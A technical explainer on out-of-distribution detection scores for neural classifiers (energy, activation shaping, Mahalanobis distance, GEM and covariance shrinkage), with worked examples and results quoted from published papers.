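The constant $Z$ makes the density integrate to one. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) repeats the usual argument that $Z$ is the same for every input, so a detector can ignore it and rank inputs by $-E(x)$ instead of $\log p(x)$.

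This is correct for the density that the formula defines, but that density need not resemble the distribution of the training data. If we add the same function $c(x)$ to every logit, the factor $e^{c(x)}$ cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities and the loss don't change. But the energy becomes $E(x) - c(x)$. Since $c(x)$ can be any function, the energy can be any function too, and the loss is the same for all of them.

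Subtracting the average logit from every logit is one such shift, and it leaves the classifier's answers and probabilities unchanged. The first two inputs in the table above both become (5.7, −2.3, −3.3) and so have the same energy, while (5, 5, 5) becomes (0, 0, 0) and drops to last place.

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues described this freedom in the logits in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), a year before the energy score appeared. They used it to build JEM, a model trained to maximise $\log p(x)$ as well as $\log p(y \mid x)$. The first term depends on the energy, so shifting all of an image's logits by the same amount now changes the training objective. Maximising this term requires samples from the model, which JEM produces by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the image to lower its energy, with a little noise added at each step. Training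 then lowers the energy of real images and raises that of the samples. This made training less stable, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.9%, against 95.8% for an ordinary network of similar design.

If energy worked because it approximates a density, JEM should do better than an ordinary classifier, since it is trained to make its energy represent one. Liu and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.91 for an ordinary classifier's energy on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but only 0.67 for JEM's likelihood. JEM only approximates the density, so this result isn't conclusive, but it makes density a poor explanation for the success of energy.

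The same comparison lists an AUROC of 0.64 for Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods. Grathwohl and colleagues report the same figure for the softmax confidence of a Glow model with class labels, but only 0.07 for that model's likelihood. They also measured 0.93 for the softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier, slightly above the 0.91 for energy. These results favour classifiers over density models on this pair of datasets, but not energy over softmax confidence.

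Another way to remove the freedom is to restrict the features. Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, object that existing scores for classifiers either lack a rigorous interpretation as likelihood or make strong assumptions about the density. Their method scales every feature vector to length one and models each class as a cluster around a direction on the sphere. If all clusters are equally concentrated and all classes equally common, the logarithm of the summed exponentials equals the log-density of the features plus a constant. (A score called GEM applies the same idea to Gaussian classes.) The equivalence holds only if the features follow this model, and training still maximizes the probability of the correct label.

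### What energy measures in practice

Since the loss does not determine the shift, something else must constrain it, or energy would hardly work at all. Part of the explanation is the output layer, which computes each logit as $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $h$ is the feature vector and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and constant for class $k$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w_k$ is $h$ multiplied by the derivative with respect to $z_k$ given above. Those derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so ordinary gradient descent never changes the sum of the class weights.

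The average logit therefore depends on the features only through the network's random initial weights. Weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, shrinks that dependence, so the average logit should vary little between inputs. Energy then mostly measures how far the highest logits rise above the average. The optimiser produces this behaviour regardless of the density of the data.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues fits this account. They tried a version of energy with a temperature $T$:

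$$E_T(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}$$

As $T$ approaches zero, $-E_T$ approaches the largest logit. For large $T$, it approaches the average logit plus a constant, so it ranks inputs by their average logit, which training does not constrain. "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" found that FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose as $T$ increased from 1 to 1,000, and recommends keeping $T = 1$.

Familiar inputs tend to have larger logits. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) report that negative energy averages 9.1 on CIFAR-10 test images and 6.0 on six unfamiliar datasets. For an ImageNet classifier, it averages 17.2 on familiar images and 12.3 on unfamiliar ones. The near-OOD datasets are closer to the familiar average, with the hardest of them averaging 14.0, compared with 11.4 for iNaturalist.

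The largest logit often works about as well as energy because it usually dominates the sum. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026) calculated in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the largest logit accounts for 97.6% of negative energy on ImageNet images and 92.3% on unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-10, the largest logit and energy had average AUROCs of 89.55% and 89.64%, respectively.

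All three scores also miss some differences between inputs, because they depend on the features only through the logits. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a network has more features than classes, the features can change in some directions without changing any logit. With 512 features and ten classes, there are at least 502 independent directions of this kind. An unfamiliar input that differs from a familiar one only along these directions has the same energy, however far apart their features are. The paper proposes inserting a narrower layer before the output and retraining with a penalty that makes the logits more sensitive in the remaining directions. This can help, but the score is no longer post-hoc because the network must be retrained.

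### The 2020 results

Liu and colleagues tested the energy score on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar data came from Textures, SVHN and four sets of scene photographs: Places365, iSUN, and two versions of LSUN, one cropped and one shrunk. The table gives averages over all six datasets.

| Training data | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax confidence | 51.04% | 90.90% |
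| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 33.01% | 91.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis distance | 37.08% | 93.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax confidence | 80.41% | 75.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 73.60% | 79.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis distance | 54.04% | 84.12% |

On CIFAR-10, energy reduced FPR95 by 18 points compared with softmax confidence but improved AUROC by only one point, and its AUROC was worse on Textures and SVHN. Energy had a better FPR95 than the Mahalanobis distance but a worse AUROC. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance was clearly better on both measures.

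The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. In Liu and colleagues' detailed results, most of energy's gain over softmax confidence on CIFAR-100 comes from cropped LSUN, where FPR95 fell from 66.54% to 35.32%. The average improvement over the other five datasets was about two points, and energy was slightly worse on SVHN. The Mahalanobis distance varied even more. With CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was 91.18% on cropped LSUN images but 21.23% on shrunken ones, where energy's was 79.47%. Both sets of images come from the same collection of scenes, so the Mahalanobis distance may have picked up the change in fine texture that shrinking causes.

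The energy score needs no settings or training data, which remains an advantage. Fine-tuning on outliers cut its average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.32%, but that changes the model.

### Changing the activations first: ReAct, ASH and SCALE

Later methods keep the energy formula but edit the features before the output layer turns them into logits. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, noticed that unfamiliar images often produce a few very large activations in an ImageNet classifier, which can inflate the logits. ReAct works in four steps:

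1. Collect the features of some ID inputs and find a limit $c$ that exceeds, for example, 90% of their activations.
2. For each new input, replace every activation above $c$ by $c$.
3. Pass the clipped features through the output layer.
4. Compute the energy of the resulting logits.

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took nearly the opposite approach with ASH, which removes the small activations. It finds a percentile within each input's own features, so it needs no training data, and sets everything below it to zero. The version ASH-P stops there. ASH-B spreads the original total evenly over the surviving activations. ASH-S multiplies the survivors by $e^r$, where

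$$r = \frac{\text{sum of all activations}}{\text{sum of the activations above the percentile}}$$

SCALE, introduced in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023), uses the same factor but multiplies all activations by it and removes none. Apart from the constants $b_k$, this multiplies every logit of an input by the same positive number, so the predicted class stays the same.

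The next table applies each method to two invented inputs, each with ten activations that total 20. The activations are evenly spread in one input and concentrated in the other. ReAct uses a limit of 3. For the other methods, the top two activations count as above the percentile.

| Method | Evenly spread | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 3, six 2s, two 1s | 8, 6, six 1s, two 0s |
| ReAct | No change | 3, 3, six 1s, two 0s |
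| ASH-P | 3, 3, eight 0s | 8, 6, eight 0s |
| ASH-B | 10, 10, eight 0s | 10, 10, eight 0s |
| ASH-S | 84, 84, eight 0s | 33, 25, eight 0s |
| SCALE | All multiplied by 28 | All multiplied by 4.2 |

ReAct, ASH-S and SCALE all favour inputs with evenly spread activations, which helps if familiar inputs have more even activations than unfamiliar ones. ASH-B discards the activations' sizes and keeps only which ones were largest.

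On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues cut energy's average FPR95 over four unfamiliar datasets from 58.41% to 31.43%. When Djurisic and colleagues tested the same setup, ASH-P lowered FPR95 only to 50.32%, while ASH-B and ASH-S lowered it to 22.73% and 22.80%. Removing small activations therefore contributes little without the second step.

ReAct's performance depends on where the clipping limit is set. With the limit at the 65th percentile, FPR95 was 74.62%, worse than with no clipping. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile by testing on images of random noise, which avoids tuning on the real test sets. At the 90th percentile, clipping also reduced classification accuracy from 75.08% to 73.75%, but a builder can avoid this loss by choosing the label from the original features and using the clipped ones only for the score.

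How well these methods work depends on the network's design. In ResNet-50, a function replaces negative feature values with zero. Vision transformers such as ViT and Swin, and newer convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt, have both positive and negative features. These cancel in the sums that define $r$, so the factor is no longer meaningful. Kim and colleagues found that SCALE raised the AUROC of energy from 83.71% to 90.24% on ResNet-50 but lowered it from 72.82% to 51.24% on a version of Swin.

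ASH does even worse on such networks. *CORE* (2026) describes ASH's performance on a vision transformer as near chance and attributes this to a lack of sparsity, because transformer features contain few near-zero values that ASH could safely remove. Guglielmo and Masana measured a consistent AUROC of 52.57% for ASH-B on a vision transformer, but only 22.68% for ASH-S, which means that ASH-S usually ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones.

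Even without negative features, scaling can make detection worse. The theory behind SCALE requires the ratio of the average activation to the standard deviation to be higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. Guglielmo and Masana found that this condition fails in three of OpenOOD's four main test set-ups. On CIFAR-10, SCALE raised FPR95 from 48.24% to 71.77%. In *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) found that it lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 35.50% to 21.05%, but they used a different selection of unfamiliar datasets and their own trained network. Anyone choosing SCALE for its ImageNet results therefore has good reason to test it again on their own model.

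### Successors from 2026

Kim and colleagues fix SCALE by using absolute values in both sums, so that large negative activations count as large. On the version of Swin mentioned above, this change alone raises AUROC from 51.24% to 81.05%.

They also reduce the scaling factor when the evidence for the predicted class is mixed. The logit for that class is a sum of positive and negative contributions, one per feature. Contributions of 6, 3 and −1 add up to 8, and so do 9, 6 and −7, but the negative part makes up 10% of the total absolute value in the first case and 32% in the second. Kim and colleagues found that this share tends to be higher for unfamiliar images on all the networks they examined. Averaged over ten ImageNet networks, the full method has an AUROC of 85.81%, compared with 73.91% for plain energy and 71.28% for SCALE. On CIFAR-100, the full method did worse than several older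 methods.

Guglielmo and Masana's method, Ranked Activation Shift, drops the scaling factor. It sorts the activations of each ID input by size and averages them rank by rank into a reference profile. For a new input, it replaces the largest activation with the largest value in the profile, the second largest with the second, and so on. Inputs then differ only in how the same activation values are arranged. On one ConvNeXt model, this raised AUROC from 59.36% to 84.86%, although SCALE remained better on ResNet-50, at 90.42% against 86.55%.

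This result also helps explain why energy works. Inputs with the same set of feature values have feature vectors of the same length, so length cannot separate them. The remaining signal must come from how well the large activations line up with a class's weights. Guglielmo and Masana also found that unfamiliar inputs have weaker top activations than familiar ones on CIFAR-10 but stronger ones on ImageNet, which would explain why clipping large activations helps so much more on ImageNet. Larger features don't guarantee larger logits, however, because negative energy was lower for unfamiliar inputs on both datasets.

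Catalyst, a method from Hassan and colleagues, uses information from one step earlier in the network. Many convolutional networks obtain each feature by averaging a small map of activations, which discards the map's peak and its variation. Catalyst sums the peaks (or another such statistic) over all maps after clipping extreme values, and multiplies the energy score by the total. On CIFAR-10 this reduced FPR95 from 35.50% to 16.59%, and to 13.19% when combined with ReAct. But when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, it was only marginally better than SCALE. It also doesn't apply to vision transformers that lack the averaging step.

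### Training methods that compress the logits

All of these scores rely on familiar inputs producing high logits, but several common training methods limit how large the logits can get. Label smoothing, for example, takes $\epsilon$ from the correct class's target probability of 1 and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes, including the correct one. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a thousand classes, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others.

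With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct logit and the others grows, but with these smoothed labels it is lowest when the gap is $\log(0.9001/0.0001)$, or 9.1. If the average logit is zero, negative energy is then 9.2 for a perfectly fitted input and 6.9 for one whose logits are all equal. This range is only 2.3, whereas the largest logit can still vary from 0 to 9.1. Small fluctuations among the other 999 logits could therefore harm the energy score more than the largest-logit score.

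Label smoothing can also disrupt how the scores rank inputs. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trace this to the gradient. Smoothing lowers the top class's target by $\epsilon(1 - 1/K)$ if that class is correct, and raises it from 0 to $\epsilon/K$ if it is wrong. The largest logit therefore shrinks most on the inputs that the classifier is most likely to get right. They showed that this makes misclassified inputs harder to detect, and that normalising the logits after training recovers much of the lost performance. The mechanism probably affects OOD detection too, since it lowers the high logits of typical familiar inputs, but their experiments do not test this.

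Two other methods soften the labels by mixing images. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) describes MixUp as training a network on weighted averages of two examples and of their labels. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and divides the label between their classes in proportion to area. For a mixture of 70% cat and 30% dog, the loss is lowest when the "cat" logit is only 0.85 above the "dog" logit. Training therefore puts less pressure on the network to produce one very high logit.

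The evidence on detection only partly supports this reasoning. *CutMix* (2019), which introduced the method, tested softmax confidence on seven unfamiliar datasets, including two kinds of random noise. CutMix improved detection over ordinary training, while MixUp made it considerably worse despite improving classification accuracy. Mixed images may teach a network something useful about partial evidence that outweighs the loss of range, at least for softmax confidence.

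Training recipes for modern ImageNet classifiers such as Swin and ConvNeXt usually combine label smoothing, MixUp and CutMix. In Kim and colleagues' tests, energy had a lower AUROC than softmax confidence on seven of ten ImageNet networks. The exceptions were two ResNets and MobileNetV2, all older designs. On ConvNeXt, the AUROC was 80.33% for softmax confidence, 73.80% for the largest logit and 57.63% for energy, which is the order that would be expected if compressed logits caused the drop. But the networks also differ in architecture, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of training from that of architecture.

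## Computing the Mahalanobis distance from the classifier's features

The Mahalanobis distance uses the classifier's whole feature vector, whereas output-based scores depend on the features only through one number per class. P. C. Mahalanobis introduced the distance in 1936 to compare groups of measurements. Applied to a classifier, it measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class, relative to how much the features of familiar inputs vary in that direction.

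### The procedure

The builder passes the training data through the network once and records the feature vector $h_i$ and label $y_i$ of each of the $N$ inputs, of which $N_k$ belong to class $k$. The rest takes four steps:

1. Compute the mean of each class:

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} h_i$$

2. Subtract from each feature vector the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix from all the differences:

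$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(h_i-\mu_k)(h_i-\mu_k)^\top$$

3. Invert $\Sigma$.
4. For a new input with features $h$, compute the distance to every class mean and keep the smallest:

$$d(h) = \min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k)$$

The novelty score is $-d(h)$. Strictly speaking, $d$ is a squared distance, but taking the square root would not change the ranking.

A small example has two features and two classes, with means $(0,0)$ and $(6,0)$. The shared covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(4, 0.25)$, so within each class, familiar inputs have a standard deviation of 2 along the first feature and 0.5 along the second.

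| Point | Euclidean distance to nearest mean | Mahalanobis distance to $(0,0)$ | Mahalanobis distance to $(6,0)$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,0)$ | 3 | 9/4 = 2.25 | 9/4 = 2.25 | 2.25 |
| $(0,2)$ | 2 | 4/0.25 = 16 | 36/4 + 4/0.25 = 25 | 16 |

The point $(0,2)$ is nearer to a class mean than $(3,0)$ is in Euclidean distance, but it lies four standard deviations away, in a direction where familiar inputs vary little, while $(3,0)$ lies only one and a half standard deviations away. If the classes are Gaussian, about a third of a class's members have a larger Mahalanobis distance from their mean than $(3,0)$ does, and only about one in 3,000 has a larger distance than $(0,2)$ does.

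### Two assumptions and a log-density

The formula follows from a model with two assumptions. The features of each class have a Gaussian distribution, and every class has the same covariance matrix. With $m$ features, the log-density of class $k$ is then

$$\log p(h \mid k) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma - \tfrac{m}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The last two terms are the same for every input and every class, so ranking inputs by $-d$ ranks them by their density under the nearest class. The Mahalanobis distance is therefore close to a likelihood-based score that uses a very simple density model, fitted to features instead of pixels. According to the argument of Järve and colleagues, such a score suits outliers spread uniformly over the feature space.

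Giving each class its own covariance would make the model more flexible but much harder to fit. With 1,024 features, a covariance matrix has 524,800 separate entries, and ImageNet has only about 1,200 training images per class.

Lee and colleagues justified the model by its connection to the softmax. If both assumptions hold and all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities that are exactly the softmax of these logits:

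$$z_k = \mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}h - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$$

The term $-\tfrac{1}{2}h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ appears in every class's log-density, so it cancels. The remaining terms are linear in $h$, as in a network's output layer. Gaussian features are therefore compatible with a softmax classifier, but using one doesn't guarantee Gaussian features, because a linear output layer can also separate features that are far from Gaussian. Lee and colleagues say only that the features "might" follow the model. As evidence, they showed that assigning each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the network's own softmax.

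Müller and Hein tested the two assumptions directly on ImageNet models and found that several strong classifiers violate both. Relative Mahalanobis distance and feature normalisation are meant to correct the resulting errors.

### The original method and its tuning

The version that Lee and colleagues published in 2018 does considerably more than the four steps above. It computes class means and a covariance matrix at several layers of the network, after averaging each map of activations down to one number. For a new image $x$, it then works as follows:

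1. At each layer, find the nearest class.
2. Change every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that reduces the distance to that class:

$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x d(x))$$

3. Pass the changed image through the network and compute the distance again.
4. Add up the layers' scores, each multiplied by its own weight.

Changing the pixels helps if it reduces the distance to the nearest class more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. ODIN, a 2017 method, divides the logits by a large constant and then makes a similar change to the pixels to raise softmax confidence.

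Lee and colleagues measured what each part contributes, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the unfamiliar data.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 67.53% | 89.88% |
| ODIN | 13.45% | 96.65% |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 45.49% | 93.92% |
| With changed pixels | 7.74% | 98.30% |
| With several layers | 8.55% | 98.37% |
| With both | 3.58% | 99.14% |

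The distance on its own beats softmax confidence but not ODIN. Most of the improvement in FPR95 comes from the additions, which require tuning. Lee and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ and the layer weights using 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 unfamiliar ones from the same dataset that supplied the test outliers. They fitted the weights by logistic regression, which amounts to training a small classifier to recognise SVHN. ODIN's settings were tuned in a similar way, but it has no layer weights to fit.

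Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested what happens when the weights are fitted on different outliers from those in the test. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC on LSUN scenes was 98.2% with weights fitted on LSUN and 98.4% with weights fitted on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. It fell to 43.4%, which is worse than chance, with weights fitted on SVHN. Classifiers trained on SVHN did not show this drop, and their AUROC was at least 98.6% on outliers not used for fitting.

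Lee and colleagues anticipated the objection and also tuned their method without OOD data. They used adversarial examples instead, which are familiar images with small changes designed to fool the classifier. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet with SVHN as the unfamiliar data, this reduced the AUROC from 98.4% to 84.4%. Softmax confidence, which needs no tuning, had 79.5%, so the method's lead shrank from 19 points to 5.

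Early results for "Mahalanobis" are hard to compare with those of other scores, partly for this reason and partly because later papers use the name for different versions. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) kept the change to the pixels but used only the final features, because fitting layer weights requires outliers. With standard settings for every method, Mahalanobis beat softmax confidence on 14 of 16 pairs of datasets and ODIN on 12.

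Most current work also drops the change to the pixels. This leaves the four-step procedure above, which Müller and Hein describe as free of hyperparameters. It also needs no gradients, so one pass through the network is enough. However, it ignores the earlier layers, which Lee and colleagues often found better than the final features at detecting LSUN and TinyImageNet. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) examines MahaAD, a detector that keeps these layers without fitting weights by adding up the distances from all layers of a pretrained network.

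### Why the distance works when its assumptions fail

Kamoi and Kobayashi considered the shared covariance implausible. A softmax classifier compares features with class weights mainly by angle, so each class tends to stretch outwards from the origin in its own direction, and a single covariance cannot fit them all. They illustrated this with a two-feature network, where the distance described the classes badly. Since the score still worked well on ordinary networks, they suspected that it did so because those networks have many features.

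Their analysis splits the distance into separate contributions. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are perpendicular directions in feature space, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the familiar features along direction $i$. If $y_i$ is the input's displacement from the class mean along that direction, the distance to that mean is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Dividing by $\lambda_i$ gives small displacements a large effect along directions in which familiar inputs barely vary. A displacement of 0.1 along a direction with variance 0.0001 adds 100 to the distance, as much as a displacement of 10 along a direction with variance 1.

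Kamoi and Kobayashi ranked the 512 feature directions of a CIFAR-10 ResNet by variance and separated the first nine, which account for about 70% of the variance, from the other 503. A simple classifier was 94.1% accurate with only the first nine, the same as with all 512, and 20.5% accurate with only the other 503, where guessing would give 10%. However, the other 503 were better than the first nine for detecting SVHN.

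| Distance | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all 512 directions | 93.92% |
| Mahalanobis, first 9 | 88.09% |
| Mahalanobis, other 503 | 94.05% |
| Mahalanobis, all 512, one Gaussian for all classes | 93.92% |
| Euclidean | 89.33% |

The whole advantage of Mahalanobis distance over Euclidean distance therefore comes from directions that hardly matter for classification. This also weakens the evidence for the Gaussian model from Lee and colleagues, who found that nearest-mean classification is accurate, because that accuracy tests the model mainly in the few directions that separate the classes.

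A plausible explanation is that training suppresses variation irrelevant to the labels only for images like those in the training set, so other images can still produce it. Output-based scores barely detect this variation, because a direction that does little to separate the classes has little effect on the differences between logits. In the two-class example, the logits are $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 1.5h_1 - 4.5$. Neither depends on the second feature, so $(0,2)$ has the same logits as the class mean $(0,0)$.

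The row for one Gaussian refers to a simplified score that Kamoi and Kobayashi call the marginal Mahalanobis distance. It replaces the class means with the mean of all training features and computes the covariance around that mean. On most of their dataset pairs it did about as well as the original score, although it uses no labels. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies nearly the same score to pretrained networks when no class labels are available.

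If the Mahalanobis distance and output-based scores use different information, combining them should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this by adding ODIN's score to the marginal distances, with weights fitted on SVHN. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the combination raised the AUROC on LSUN from 71.6% to 84.5%, but for a ResNet it lowered the AUROC from 76.7% to 56.4%. The two scores complement each other in most of their tests, but a fitted combination can fail on outliers unlike those used to fit it.

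Low-variance directions can also be mostly noise. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026), in *ReMaD*, studied general-purpose image encoders trained on captioned pictures and not trained further on the target classes. Many of an encoder's features may be irrelevant to a new task, which leaves some eigenvalues close to zero, and dividing by them magnifies the noise. ReMaD keeps only the highest-variance directions that together explain 95% or 99% of the variance, and it uses only the eigenvalues to choose between the two thresholds. Across three encoders and four sets of familiar data, it beat both the full Mahalanobis distance and Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 averages, each taken over near-OOD or far-OOD datasets.

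This conflicts with Kamoi and Kobayashi's result less than it seems to. They removed the nine directions with the most variance, and ReMaD removes those that contribute the last few per cent of it, so the directions in between could carry the useful signal in both cases. The networks also differ, since Kamoi and Kobayashi's had been trained on the familiar classes. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) also found that success depends heavily on the network and varies with how within-class variance is distributed over directions. A builder can inspect the eigenvalues without any outliers, and has good reason to do so before relying on the smallest ones.

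### GEM: adding up the classes

Taking the nearest class gives the density of one Gaussian, but the familiar data as a whole is a mixture of all of them. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score called GEM that adds the classes' densities instead:

$$\mathrm{GEM}(h) = \log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k)\right)$$

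If the two assumptions hold and the classes are equally common, this equals the log-density of the familiar features plus a constant. It has the same form as the negative energy, with each class's logit replaced by minus half the Mahalanobis distance to that class.

Morteza and Li also used the model to show that ordinary energy need not follow the density, even for a classifier with perfect class probabilities. The linear logits given earlier produce the correct probabilities but omit the term $-\tfrac{1}{2}h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, which shifts all of an input's logits by the same amount and so cancels in the softmax. The negative energy of these logits is therefore $\mathrm{GEM}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$, and the extra term grows with distance from the origin. The table shows the effect in the two-class example.

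| Point | Mahalanobis distance | GEM | Negative energy | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 98.9% |
| $(3,0)$ | 2.25 | −0.43 | 0.69 | 50.0% |
| $(0,2)$ | 16 | −7.99 | 0.01 | 98.9% |
| $(20,0)$ | 49 | −24.5 | 25.5 | 100.0% |

The point $(20,0)$ scores as the most familiar of the four under both energy and softmax confidence, although it is seven standard deviations from the nearest mean. Centring the logits, which ordinary training roughly does, would not change this.

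GEM and the Mahalanobis distance rank these four points in the same order, but they can rank points between classes differently. The point $(-2.5,0)$ has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.56, which ranks it as more familiar than $(3,0)$. GEM gives it −0.78, below the −0.43 of $(3,0)$, because both classes contribute to the density halfway between them.

Such disagreements should be rare in a real network. GEM exceeds the halved, negated distance by at most $\log K$, which is 4.6 for a hundred classes. It reaches that limit only when all classes are equally near. With 512 Gaussian features, the halved distance of a familiar input from its own class mean averages 256, with a standard deviation of 16. Morteza and Li's results, averaged over the same six unfamiliar datasets that Liu and colleagues used, are consistent with this.

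| Training data | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 33.01% | 91.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis distance | 36.96% | 93.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | GEM | 37.21% | 93.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 73.60% | 79.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis distance | 57.01% | 82.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | GEM | 57.03% | 82.67% |

The Mahalanobis distance already provides all of the 16.57-point gain over energy that Morteza and Li emphasise for GEM on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 54.04% for the Mahalanobis distance in their version of this comparison, so implementation details matter far more than the choice between using the nearest class and summing over all classes. GEM's theoretical advantage also depends on the Gaussian model and on treating density as the ideal score, which is correct only for certain outliers.

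Their simulations are more useful as a warning about large feature spaces. With outliers at a fixed distance from the class means, FPR95 rose as the number of features increased from 100 to 1,000. Suppose the outliers' centre has a squared distance of 100 from a class mean. An outlier's squared distance to that mean is then about 100 higher, on average, than a class member's. The class members' squared distances have a standard deviation of 14 with 100 features but 45 with 1,000, so the same difference is much harder to detect with 1,000 features.

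### Estimating the covariance from limited data

The class means are easy to estimate, but estimating the covariance matrix can require a lot of data. A covariance matrix estimated from $n$ inputs has rank at most $n-1$. If $n-1$ is smaller than the number of features, the estimated variance is zero in some directions and the matrix has no inverse. Software can substitute a pseudoinverse, but this ignores those directions, even if outliers would stand out in them.

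In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) isolated this effect in a language model that sorts chatbot requests by what the user wants. They trained it on five examples per class, then varied only the data used to estimate the covariance of its 768 features. The AUROC was 84.98% with the 60 training examples and 98.92% with about 30,000 examples and the same network. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, which is fewer than the number of features.

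Image classifiers can have the same problem. When Tajwar and colleagues used a tenth of the training data, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on only 3 of 16 pairs, down from 12 with all of it. They attribute the drop to the covariance, although their classifiers also had less data to learn from. Lee and colleagues reported that their method stayed accurate with few training images, but they used the version with tuned layer weights.

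The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{m}\,I$$

The fraction $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/m$ is the average variance per direction. Any $\alpha$ above zero raises the smallest eigenvalues and makes the matrix invertible, but also moves the score towards Euclidean distance. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the covariance in the two-class example becomes $\mathrm{diag}(3.81, 0.44)$, and the distances of $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$ change from 2.25 and 16 to 2.36 and 9.14. With $\alpha = 1$, they are 4.24 and 1.88, so $(3,0)$ becomes the farther point.

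The Ledoit–Wolf estimator calculates $\alpha$ from the data by minimising the expected squared error of the matrix. Talur and colleagues compared it with a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.1 and with a matrix that keeps the feature variances and sets all covariances to zero. The table gives the AUROC for three of their datasets.

| Covariance estimate | ROSTD, 5 per class | SNIPS, 5 per class | CLINC150, 10 per class |
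|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 85.13% | 76.63% | 96.07% |
| Variances only | 93.87% | 90.46% | 95.73% |
| Shrinkage, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 94.39% | 90.23% | 96.05% |
| Ledoit–Wolf | 94.33% | 90.23% | 96.00% |
| Energy, for comparison | 93.92% | 88.92% | 95.99% |

CLINC150's 150 classes provide 1,500 examples, about twice the number of features, and correction makes no difference there. On the two smaller samples, any of the three corrections improves the Mahalanobis score from clearly worse than energy to about as good or slightly better. *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that shrinkage had little effect on MahaAD's overall performance, which agrees with the CLINC150 result. Ledoit–Wolf is still a sensible default because it leaves nothing to tune, and *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) uses it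 for a detector that scores individual objects within an image.

A simpler option is to add a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix before inverting it. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) adds $10^{-5}$ for a classifier of brain recordings. The effect depends on the scale of the features. Adding $10^{-5}$ barely changes a variance of 0.1 but makes a variance of $10^{-8}$ about a thousand times larger.

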